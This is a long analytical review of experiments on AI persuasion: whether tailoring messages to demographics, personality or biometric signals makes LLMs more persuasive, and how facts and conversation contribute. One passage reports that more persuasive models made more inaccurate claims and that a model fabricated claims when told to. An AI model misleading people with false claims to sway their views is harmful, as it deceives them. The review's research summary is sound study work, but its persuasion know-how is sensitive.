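GPT-4 received the same instructions for accurate and false targeting, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the fit between message and reader. The instructions for the generic message differed slightly. On digital privacy, messages tailored to the wrong person were just as persuasive as those tailored to the right one, so the fit did not explain their persuasiveness. On NATO, accurate targeting beat false targeting by almost 5 points, but the generic message still beat accurate targeting. Tailoring to the wrong person can evidently make a message less persuasive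 than a generic one, even where tailoring to the right person doesn't make it more persuasive. Averaged over the four issues, accurate targeting beat false targeting by 1.7 points, which was not significant (P = 0.152), while the generic message beat false targeting significantly.

Using more information about the reader didn't reliably make messages more persuasive. Each additional attribute added 0.13 points on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. No particular attribute stood out. The targeted messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but this was the only significant difference among six demographic breakdowns, so it could be due to chance.

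Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive case for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have been right about the average member of a group but written for a stereotype, because training on human feedback can push a model toward the most common view in each group. A message for "a Democrat" could then put off the many Democrats who don't fit the stereotype.

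### The dispute with Teeny and Matz

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz published a letter cautioning against reading these results as proof that generative AI can't enhance personalized persuasion. They argued that GPT-4 hadn't personalized the messages enough. They also thought a null result was unsurprising when tailoring to "simple sociodemographics", as opposed to the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research.

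Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, mostly accept the first point and say they never claimed that personalization doesn't work. Their original paper had noted that better models or methods might find an advantage. They find the second point puzzling, because decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes. Campaigns also have access to these attributes, but rarely to someone's openness score. They add that several of the studies Teeny and Matz cite did not directly measure attitude change in a randomized experiment.

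Hackenburg and Margetts have the stronger argument about measurement, because their own data show how ratings can mislead. Readers of accurately tailored messages were about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would best persuade people somewhat similar to themselves. They noticed the fit, at least slightly, but their opinions changed no more than those of readers who saw generic messages.

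Still, Teeny and Matz are right that age and party are a weak basis for choosing an argument. Party affects what people think, but it may not affect which argument will change their minds. Two Democrats may oppose a policy for different reasons. A profile that recorded those reasons might do much better, though using it would be closer to answering objections than to trait-based targeting. Kellogg Insight reports that the two critics have since built a framework for this research. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* classifies experiments by the personal information they use, the complexity of the personalization and the way they deliver the message, which should make it easier to see whether two studies disagree or have tested different things.

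### A targeted message against a conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailoring with conversation. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on how schools should handle controversial topics with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial position, except with people who started out neutral. There were four persuasive treatments:

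- a single generic message
- a single message based on the participant's background, including age, religion, income, occupation and party
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 introduced no new arguments and asked questions to help people persuade themselves

The control groups either read a message about board games or chatted about them. Argyle and colleagues predicted that the treatments would be increasingly effective in the order listed, with the generic message weakest. Instead, the generic message, the targeted message and the direct conversation had similar effects. Most treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The results were similar for how likely participants said they were to vote for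 a candidate with the position GPT-4 had defended.

The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, which is good by the standards of the field. But they could have missed a 1-point gain from targeting, which would have increased the effect of a typical message by a quarter or more.

The experiments also don't show what conversation adds without a profile, because GPT-4 had the participant's background in both conversational treatments. For most readers, even the "generic" message depended on which side they were on. A model without this information will waste some messages on people who already agree.

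Argyle and colleagues had a model write a one-sentence summary of the main argument in each of GPT-4's texts. The full texts differed clearly between treatments, but the summaries overlapped heavily, so GPT-4 had made largely the same case to different people and presented it differently. Differences in the quality of the arguments therefore couldn't explain the results. The overlap may also help explain why tailoring achieved so little. In the formula, the gain comes from giving people different messages that suit them better, and changing only how a single argument is presented may not add much.

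### Donation appeals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations, which are harder to elicit than high ratings. Participants saw six short social media posts for six cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. Humans wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for young, secular, left-leaning women.

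In the first study, with 658 participants, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts did worse than correctly personalized ones. In the second study, with 642 participants, personalized posts did raise more, receiving 13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. False personalization did not reduce donations compared with a generic post, but it still lowered ratings and the number of likes.

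Caffier and colleagues think personalization worked in the second study because the human writers were better matched to their readers. In the first study, graduate students and other academically trained writers had to address many kinds of people. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and could win a bonus if their posts raised the most money. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so the change can't have come from them. The explanation is still a guess, because the effect of personalization on donations did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

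The ratings give little sign that tailoring made GPT-4.5's own posts more persuasive. In the second study, readers rated its personalized posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic posts 4.94. Its falsely personalized posts scored 4.55, whereas false personalization made no significant difference to the ratings of human posts. Perhaps GPT-4.5 tailored its posts more heavily than the human writers did, which put off mismatched readers but didn't make the posts more persuasive to the intended ones.

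Both studies measured how people split a small gift among posts they saw side by side. A post that received more may simply have received money that would otherwise have gone to the other posts, so the results don't show that personalized appeals would increase total giving.

### Advertisements

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested one-line phone advertisements on 400 people. GPT-3.5 wrote some for people high in openness and others for people high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. Open people rated the openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, while others rated it 3.71. Anxious people rated the neuroticism advertisement lower than others did, though the difference was not significant. They may not enjoy a message that plays on their anxieties. The openness result is weaker than it looks, because it compares two kinds of people reading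 the same advertisement, and open people may simply be keener on new phones.

A second experiment with 800 people used newer models, including GPT-5, and no personalization. The AI advertisements relied on general principles of persuasion, such as citing experts or pointing to a product's popularity. Participants preferred them to human-made ones by 59.1% to 40.9%. The preference didn't vary significantly by age or gender, so a campaign choosing between the AI and human-made advertisements would have gained little by targeting on either trait.

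Real advertising platforms complicate these experiments because the platform also controls who sees each advertisement. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran paid advertisements on Meta's platforms for a travel article in *The Guardian*, targeting British women, men, young adults and older adults separately.

 

Each group's campaign had five versions: one with only a picture, one with generic text and three with text that a language model had personalized in different ways. None of the three personalized versions significantly increased likes, shares and other engagement overall. The version with tone and language adapted to the audience significantly reduced engagement among older adults.

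In most groups, the picture without any text did about as well as the other versions. Among women, for instance, 26% of those who saw it engaged with it, compared with 25% to 27% for the personalized versions. If the text has little effect, tailoring it can't have much effect either.

El Fraihi and colleagues also surveyed 800 people from the same four groups. Men, women and young adults said they preferred the generic text, although it had done no better on the platform. Older adults thought their peers would like the adapted tone best, but that version had put older adults off.

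Personalized wording did change whom Meta's delivery system reached. With no target audience set, wording aimed at women cut the share of men among those reached from about 63% to 54%. Two of the three versions aimed at older adults reduced that group's share instead, from 14% to about 8%. Because the system keeps choosing who sees each version, the engagement figures don't come from a true randomized experiment. They also concern a single article, and a like doesn't show that a reader changed their opinion.

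Clicks can also mislead if they reflect novelty. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, researchers who studied AI-personalized video advertisements cautioned that people may have clicked because such videos grab attention, and that the effect may wear off as the videos become common.

### What stronger models could change

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are long out of date, so their failures at tailoring are poor evidence about current models. In two of their three explanations, Hackenburg and Margetts attributed their result to flaws in the model's understanding of its audience, and a better model could understand its audience better. In the sugar-tax example, this would be like raising the accuracy of the labels from 57% toward 100%.

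But if the same argument works best on nearly everyone, even a perfect model of each reader adds almost nothing. Stronger models also write better generic messages, which are harder for tailored messages to beat. The newer experiments are consistent with this so far. GPT-4.5's generic posts were rated as highly as its personalized ones, though even GPT-4.5 is now well behind the best models.

Teeny still rates the technology's power more highly. He told Kellogg Insight that AI has allowed "the industrialization of influence", because it could tailor a message to one person as precisely as a salesman who had all the relevant information. The single-message experiments have mostly used a few demographic facts or a personality score, which is far less than a good salesman would want. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that personalization might help more in a conversation. Salvi and colleagues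 did report a large advantage in debates, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a small one in their 2025 experiments.

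## Conversation experiments in which the AI is given facts about the person

The strongest evidence that facts about a person help an AI persuade them comes from short online debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had six facts about its opponent, but not clearly more persuasive without them. In much larger experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that supplied information added less than half a percentage point, which conflicts with the debate result less than it seems to.

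### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned 900 Americans to debate either GPT-4 or another participant. They also randomized whether the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and whether the topic was one on which people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions. They ran 50 debates in each of the 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3). When GPT-4 received the six facts, they told it to use them "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing.

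Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers then assigned them a side at random, so many had to argue for something they didn't believe. The debaters had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants then rated their agreement again, which showed whether they had moved toward their opponent's side.

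The main results are changes in odds. If 40% of people finish a debate above some level of agreement with their opponent, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81% gives 1.21, which means 55% of people finish above that level.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human who had no facts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | 81.2% higher | 26.0% to 160.7% higher |
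| GPT-4 without them | 21.9% higher | 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher |
| Human with the six facts | 15.7% lower | 42.2% lower to 23.0% higher |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues restate it as personalized GPT-4 being more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 shows what the facts added. The odds were 1.812/1.219 = 1.49 times as high with the facts as without them, a barely significant difference (P = 0.04). The 95% interval, calculated from that P-value, runs from about 2% to about 117% higher odds. Salvi and colleagues write that personalized GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the version without personal information. Their best estimate is large, but the data are also compatible with almost no gain.

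It's also unclear how much personalized GPT-4 changed people's minds in absolute terms. In all the other conditions, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because they talked themselves into it. Personalized GPT-4 may have partly prevented this. In a simpler analysis, its advantage over human opponents was 0.36 points on the five-point scale (9 points on a scale from 0 to 100). This isn't a persuasive effect in the usual sense, because the experiment had no control group that didn't debate.

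Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4's personalized and unpersonalized texts on features such as analytical language, emotional tone, pronouns and reading ease, and found almost no difference. They suspect that GPT-4 personalized its texts by choosing different issues to raise. That's plausible, because an argument that school uniforms save parents money and an argument that they improve discipline could score much the same on all these measures. But the study had no condition in which GPT-4 was given false facts about the person, so we can't tell whether the arguments worked because they fitted the person.

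The result held up under two checks. Participants correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI about three quarters of the time, and people who thought they were debating an AI moved further toward their opponent's side. After the researchers adjusted for this belief, personalized GPT-4's advantage over humans was still 70.2%. They had originally planned nine conditions, with human opponents receiving the facts only if resources allowed. Their original analysis plan gave similar results.

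### A larger test with three methods

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The participants were 42,357 UK adults. The sample size usually cited, 76,977, is the total across three studies and counts many people more than once.

Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing and then talked with a model for between two and ten turns. In the treatment group, the model argued for the position. The researchers randomly varied whether it had information about the participant, and they tried three ways of using that information:

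- **Prompting.** The model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and written explanation.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models further on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. About half of these came with information about the participant, including the rating, the explanation and nine other facts, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
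- **Reward modeling.** A second model, the reward model, learned to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising one. For a random half of participants, the reward model also had their personal information.

On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect without personalization was 8.5 points, so personalization made the models about 5% more persuasive.

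No method was clearly best. The 11 estimates, which cover different studies and kinds of model, ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points. Personalized prompts made little difference for GPT-4o and other commercial models in the first conversation of the first study (−0.06), but helped GPT-4o in the second (+0.62). Personal information added 0.02 points for fine-tuned models. It added 0.89 for open models with a reward model, but only 0.35 for commercial models with a reward model in the last study. Some estimates are imprecise, and the widest interval extends to 2.17 points.

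The formula for the targeting gain predicts a small gain if people mostly respond to the same arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that people differ only a little in which messages persuade them. They add that even a small gain can matter if a campaign reaches enough people.

### What made a bigger difference

The same experiments measured several other ways of making a model more persuasive.

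| Change | Gain in points | Persuasive effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
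| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. (The first percentage looks too low, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.) Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage, but their experiments were much smaller.

Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial phase, also had large effects. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a 51% increase that made it as persuasive as GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation.

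Of the eight instructions Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the two that focused most on the listener were less persuasive than the basic instruction. "Deep canvassing", which told the model to draw out the person's views before arguing, was 1.53 points less persuasive. "Moral reframing", which told it to connect the position to the person's core values, was 0.78 points less persuasive. These results are some evidence that understanding the individual is not the main source of a model's persuasiveness, but the approaches may have failed for other reasons. Drawing someone out uses up turns in a short conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may find AI less empathic than a human canvasser.

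Deep canvassing and moral reframing also produced few fact-checkable claims. In the last study, models made about 22 such claims per conversation when told to use information, four with the basic instruction, and two with either of these approaches. Across all eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

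The link is less certain than these figures suggest. The correlation is based on only eight instructions, and the interval around it runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers randomized the instructions rather than the number of claims, so some other feature of fact-heavy conversations could explain the effect. More claims also didn't always make models more persuasive. In the last study, models told to emphasize that other people agreed with the position made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as with the basic instruction, but were 0.91 points less persuasive.

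More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were rated that way, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

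The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models may have made false claims because they ran out of true ones while trying to produce 25 relevant facts in nine minutes.

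Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personalization. It was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate.

### Why the results differ

The results seem to conflict partly because they use different baselines. The 81.2% figure measures personalized GPT-4 against a human opponent, while the 0.43-point figure measures personalized models against the same models without personal information. The comparable figure from the debates is the 49% difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information.

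Chance could explain much of what remains. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the estimated increase in the odds had to reach about 46% to be statistically significant. When a small study only just reaches significance, its estimate is probably too high, because with slightly worse luck the result would not have been significant.

The larger experiments don't have this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues report standard errors that imply final ratings vary by about 16 points among people with similar starting views. On that assumption, a gain of 0.43 points is roughly equivalent to a 5% increase in the odds. The interval from the debates starts at about 2%, so the two results may not conflict. This conversion is crude because the studies used different scales and tasks.

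There may also be real differences. GPT-4 was a weaker persuader in the debates, since without the facts it did not clearly outperform ordinary people. The researchers had limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, or three to six in a whole debate, and such a tight limit could make a profile more useful. The sugar-tax campaign, for example, had one argument suited to parents and another suited to everyone else. If it has room for only one, it gains by knowing who is a parent, but if it has room for both, it can give everyone both and let them respond to whichever they find convincing. The models in the larger experiments had much more room. Neither team varied length and personalization together, so this explanation is untested. The 200-word messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment were also short, yet tailoring didn't improve them.

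The debate format may matter more than length. Participants argued for a side chosen at random, so their arguments revealed little about their own views. If the retired nurse opposes the sugar tax but has to defend it, her arguments may not show her opponent what she finds convincing. Her age and political affiliation could then be the best clues available. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people discussed their own opinions, so the model could learn their reasons from the conversation. Those conversations also lasted seven turns on average, whereas GPT-4 had only two chances to respond to what the person had written.

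The kind of information in the profile could also matter. *Annie, Are You Okay?* suggests that this and the type of decision explain some of the mixed findings about personalization in conversations. The debates used only six demographic facts, yet found a larger gain than the studies that supplied people's own reasons. This may be because people state their reasons in conversation anyway, so giving them to the AI in advance adds little. But the later studies by Hackenburg and colleagues supplied both demographic facts and reasons, and the gains were still below 1 point.

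### Reading the body during the conversation

Wearable sensors could give a persuader information that people don't write in a profile or type in a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) tested this with 24 people in virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they had chosen to defend. In two of the conversations, the model received measures of how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied while they listened and replied. Participants didn't know the model was receiving these measures until halfway through the session.

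In the first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

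If it holds up, this is a far larger effect than any that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personalization. But the model that received the signals also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt. Without the signals, it got no such instructions. Its style also changed. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. Participants may simply have found a chatbot that made statements more convincing than one that kept asking questions.

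The researchers' pilot shows why they combined the signals with the instructions. Judges compared replies and looked for adaptation to emotion. They found it in 251 of 252 judgments when the model had both signals and instructions, but in only 38 with the instructions alone and 7 with the signals alone. So the signals affected what the model wrote. But the judges did not assess whether the model had read people's emotions correctly, and the study did not test the model with someone else's heart rate, which would be the equivalent of false targeting.

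Other features of the study call for caution. Each conversation was about a different topic. After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but they always learned about it at the midpoint, so fatigue or practice could have contributed. The model was limited to two sentences per reply, as GPT-4 had been at each stage of the debates. The sample was even smaller, and the effect on opinions was again only modestly significant (P = 0.029).

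### What the model without a profile still knows

In all these experiments, the model without a profile or sensor data still received everything the person said, so the results do not measure how much audience modeling contributes in total.

Suppose a model has a persuasive effect of 8.9 points with a profile and 8.5 without one. If it held the same conversation using neither the profile nor anything the person said, its effect might be 8.3 points, and knowing the individual would contribute 0.6 points in total. Or its effect might be 4 points, and knowing the individual would contribute 4.9 points, more than half the effect. An experiment that only adds or removes the profile would find a gain of 0.4 points in either case.

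A developer who deletes the nurse's profile therefore can't conclude from the 0.43-point result that information about her has little effect.

*Personalized to Persuade* recommends that persuasion experiments include untailored assistants. In its experiment, 407 people considered a fictional situation about which they had no prior opinion. The results suggest that an AI assistant can be more persuasive than an expert even without personalization. However, an untailored assistant still has information about the user if it can read their replies.

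The 200-word message is the closest thing to a blinded persuader in these experiments, because the model couldn't respond to the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 6.1 points for a message from GPT-4o, compared with 8.8 for a conversation with the same model. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. In both cases, the message had about two thirds of the effect of the conversation.

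The remaining third can't be credited entirely to audience modeling, because a conversation also takes longer, holds people's attention and leaves room for more claims. A longer message might have closed some of the gap. But conversation also lets people rehearse their own side, as the debaters did, which could hide some of the benefit of responding to them.

In the one comparison with a follow-up, GPT-4o's messages still had an effect of 3.0 points a month later, and its conversations 3.2. The advantage of conversation seems to have faded faster than the effect of the arguments themselves, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting difference of a point or more.

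The reward model makes it hard to separate personalization from other techniques. Even without a profile, it predicted which reply would work best given the conversation so far, so it could favor replies that suited what the person had said. On open models, it added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. Some of the rest might come from better responses to the individual, but it might also come from clearer writing or better-chosen facts that would persuade anyone.

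A more direct test would keep the conversation but make the AI's replies independent of what the person says. For example, the nurse could receive replies that the model had written to another opponent of the tax. If those replies persuaded her nearly as well as replies to her own objections, responding to what she said would account for little of the effect. The two sets of replies would need to be similar in length and number of facts, because otherwise a difference in persuasion could come from the amount of information rather than from responsiveness.

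## Experiments on why conversation persuades: answering objections and supplying many facts

In a conversation, a persuader can respond to the person's own reasons and give many more facts than fit in a short message. If most of the persuasion comes from facts that would persuade almost anyone, a blinded model would be nearly as persuasive as an ordinary one.

### One reply taken apart

Suppose the model answering the retired nurse's objection about poor families also has a profile with her age and occupation. Its reply might contain these sentences.

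| Sentence in the reply | What the model used |
|---|---|
| "You're right that poor families would pay a larger share of their income." | Her stated reason |
| "But they also have the most diabetes, so they'd gain most from drinking less sugar." | Her stated reason, and a fact |
| "After a career in nursing, you must hate seeing hospitals short of money." | A guess from her occupation |
| "You probably want your grandchildren to keep their teeth." | A guess from her age |
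| "Drinks companies often cut the sugar in their recipes to avoid a tax like this." | A fact that could go to anyone |

The sentences about poor families are responsive counterargument. The sentences about hospitals and grandchildren are trait-based targeting, which can rest on wrong assumptions about her, since she may not have grandchildren.

The sentence about diabetes shows why facts and responsiveness are hard to separate in an experiment. It states a fact, but the model chose that fact because of what she said. An experimenter who forbids the model to use facts also removes its answer to her objection.

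### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments on why conversation persuades began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, given what they had written, argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The dialogues reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

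*Science* has since published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan writes that the researchers had reported inconsistencies in how they applied their screening criteria. The reduction is still about 20% in the corrected data on 2,044 believers that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026.

The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought that people hold such beliefs to meet psychological needs and would therefore ignore evidence. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". A persuader can meet that condition only by finding out what the person believes.

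In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the dialogues at a time to see which mattered. In their first experiment, 1,290 participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking with GPT-4. The table leaves out two versions that changed only how the researchers measured belief.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
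| Original | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI uses no evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was detectably worse than the original, with an effect 7.2 points smaller after adjustment for initial belief (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4).

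None of the versions removed only rapport, but two came close. When the AI aimed to inform, it built much less rapport but used about as much evidence as in the original version, and belief fell just as far. The short replies also had less rapport. Participants who changed their minds mostly credited the AI's facts and logic.

These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the original effect. So the experiment shows that rapport isn't essential, but it might still contribute a few points.

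The experiment doesn't show that facts account for the persuasion and that knowing the person matters little, because no version kept the facts and removed the tailoring. The AI instructed not to use evidence or reasoning said that the theory was false, then told stories about other false beliefs or asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It couldn't rebut participants' reasons for their beliefs, so this version removed tailored counterarguments along with the facts. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction removed several features at once.

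Their second experiment tested the effect of removing the back-and-forth. Among 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue with GPT-5.2, by 11.8 after a single message from the same model and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The single message retained an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). But GPT-5.2 tailored that message to the belief the person had described, so a persuader may get most of the benefit of responsiveness from reading someone's reasons once. If so, limiting only the length of conversations would leave most of the effect in place.

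### What a list of facts does by itself

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing replies that ignore the person's own reasons. The experiment covered conspiracy theories about two recent events, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some believers discussed their theory with a Gemini model that argued against it. Others read a list of 15 facts about the event, with sources, and a third group debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

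| Comparison | Trump theories (472 believers) | Kirk theories (1,042 believers) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about the theory, compared with cats and dogs | 7.0 points less belief | 7.5 points less belief |
| Dialogue about the theory, compared with the list | 5.6 points less belief | 6.5 points less belief |
| List, compared with cats and dogs (by subtraction) | 1.4 points less belief | 1.0 points less belief |

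The list had less than a fifth of the dialogue's effect, while the single tailored message in the *Just the Facts* experiments had about four fifths. This suggests facts have to address the person's own theory, though the two studies used different models and kinds of theory.

The list was also a weak comparison. It set out what was known about the event but didn't argue against any particular theory, and the researchers don't describe trying to match its length to that of the dialogue, which took about seven minutes on average. A well-written generic rebuttal of the most popular theories might have done much better. The results therefore show that dialogue worked better than a fact sheet, but not how much of the advantage came from answering the individual.

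The Trump experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that persuasion depends mainly on supplying many facts. Almost nothing was known about the gunman at the time. The model devoted a smaller share of its sentences to facts and logic than in dialogues about older theories (9.7 percentage points less), and a larger share to urging caution and asking questions. Yet the dialogues were nearly as effective as those about Kirk's killing, when more was known. Reasoning with people about a claim can evidently weaken their belief in it even when facts are scarce.

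Adapting to people's values doesn't seem to have added much. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In both main treatments, the AI addressed the specific claim each participant had made, using tailored information in one and tailoring its response to the participant's values in the other. Both treatments reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

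### Conversations with voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested similar dialogues during election campaigns. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Lin and colleagues told the model to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences.

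The conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Conversations about policy moved people more than conversations about the candidates' personalities. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects exceeded 10 points.

Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of successful persuasion among the 27 strategies the researchers analyzed. Attempts to pre-empt objections were less common and less persuasive. This isn't evidence against answering objections that people actually raise, because a persuader who pre-empts an objection is guessing what the person will say.

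Lin and colleagues also found that barring models from using facts cut the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that removing personalization had no significant effect.

These are the most direct comparisons so far between facts and personalization, and facts clearly mattered more. The results are consistent with the small gain from personal information in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They also share a limitation with those experiments, which is that the model without personalization could still read what the voter wrote.

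### AI against champion debaters

In four experiments in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who are good at persuading. Participants rated a UK policy position, then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, without knowing which. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

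The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
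|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

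The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under the restrictions, the estimated difference in persuasion between the AI and the debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, which had an effect of about 14 points.

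The slower AI lost about 30% of its persuasive effect even though it read everything the person wrote. Its conversations had about as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, so it had much the same opportunity to learn about the person, but it had less room to use what it learned. A 50-word reply to the nurse can address the burden on poor families, but probably not her doubts about how the government would spend the money as well. The restriction therefore limited how well the AI could answer objections, as well as how many facts it could supply.

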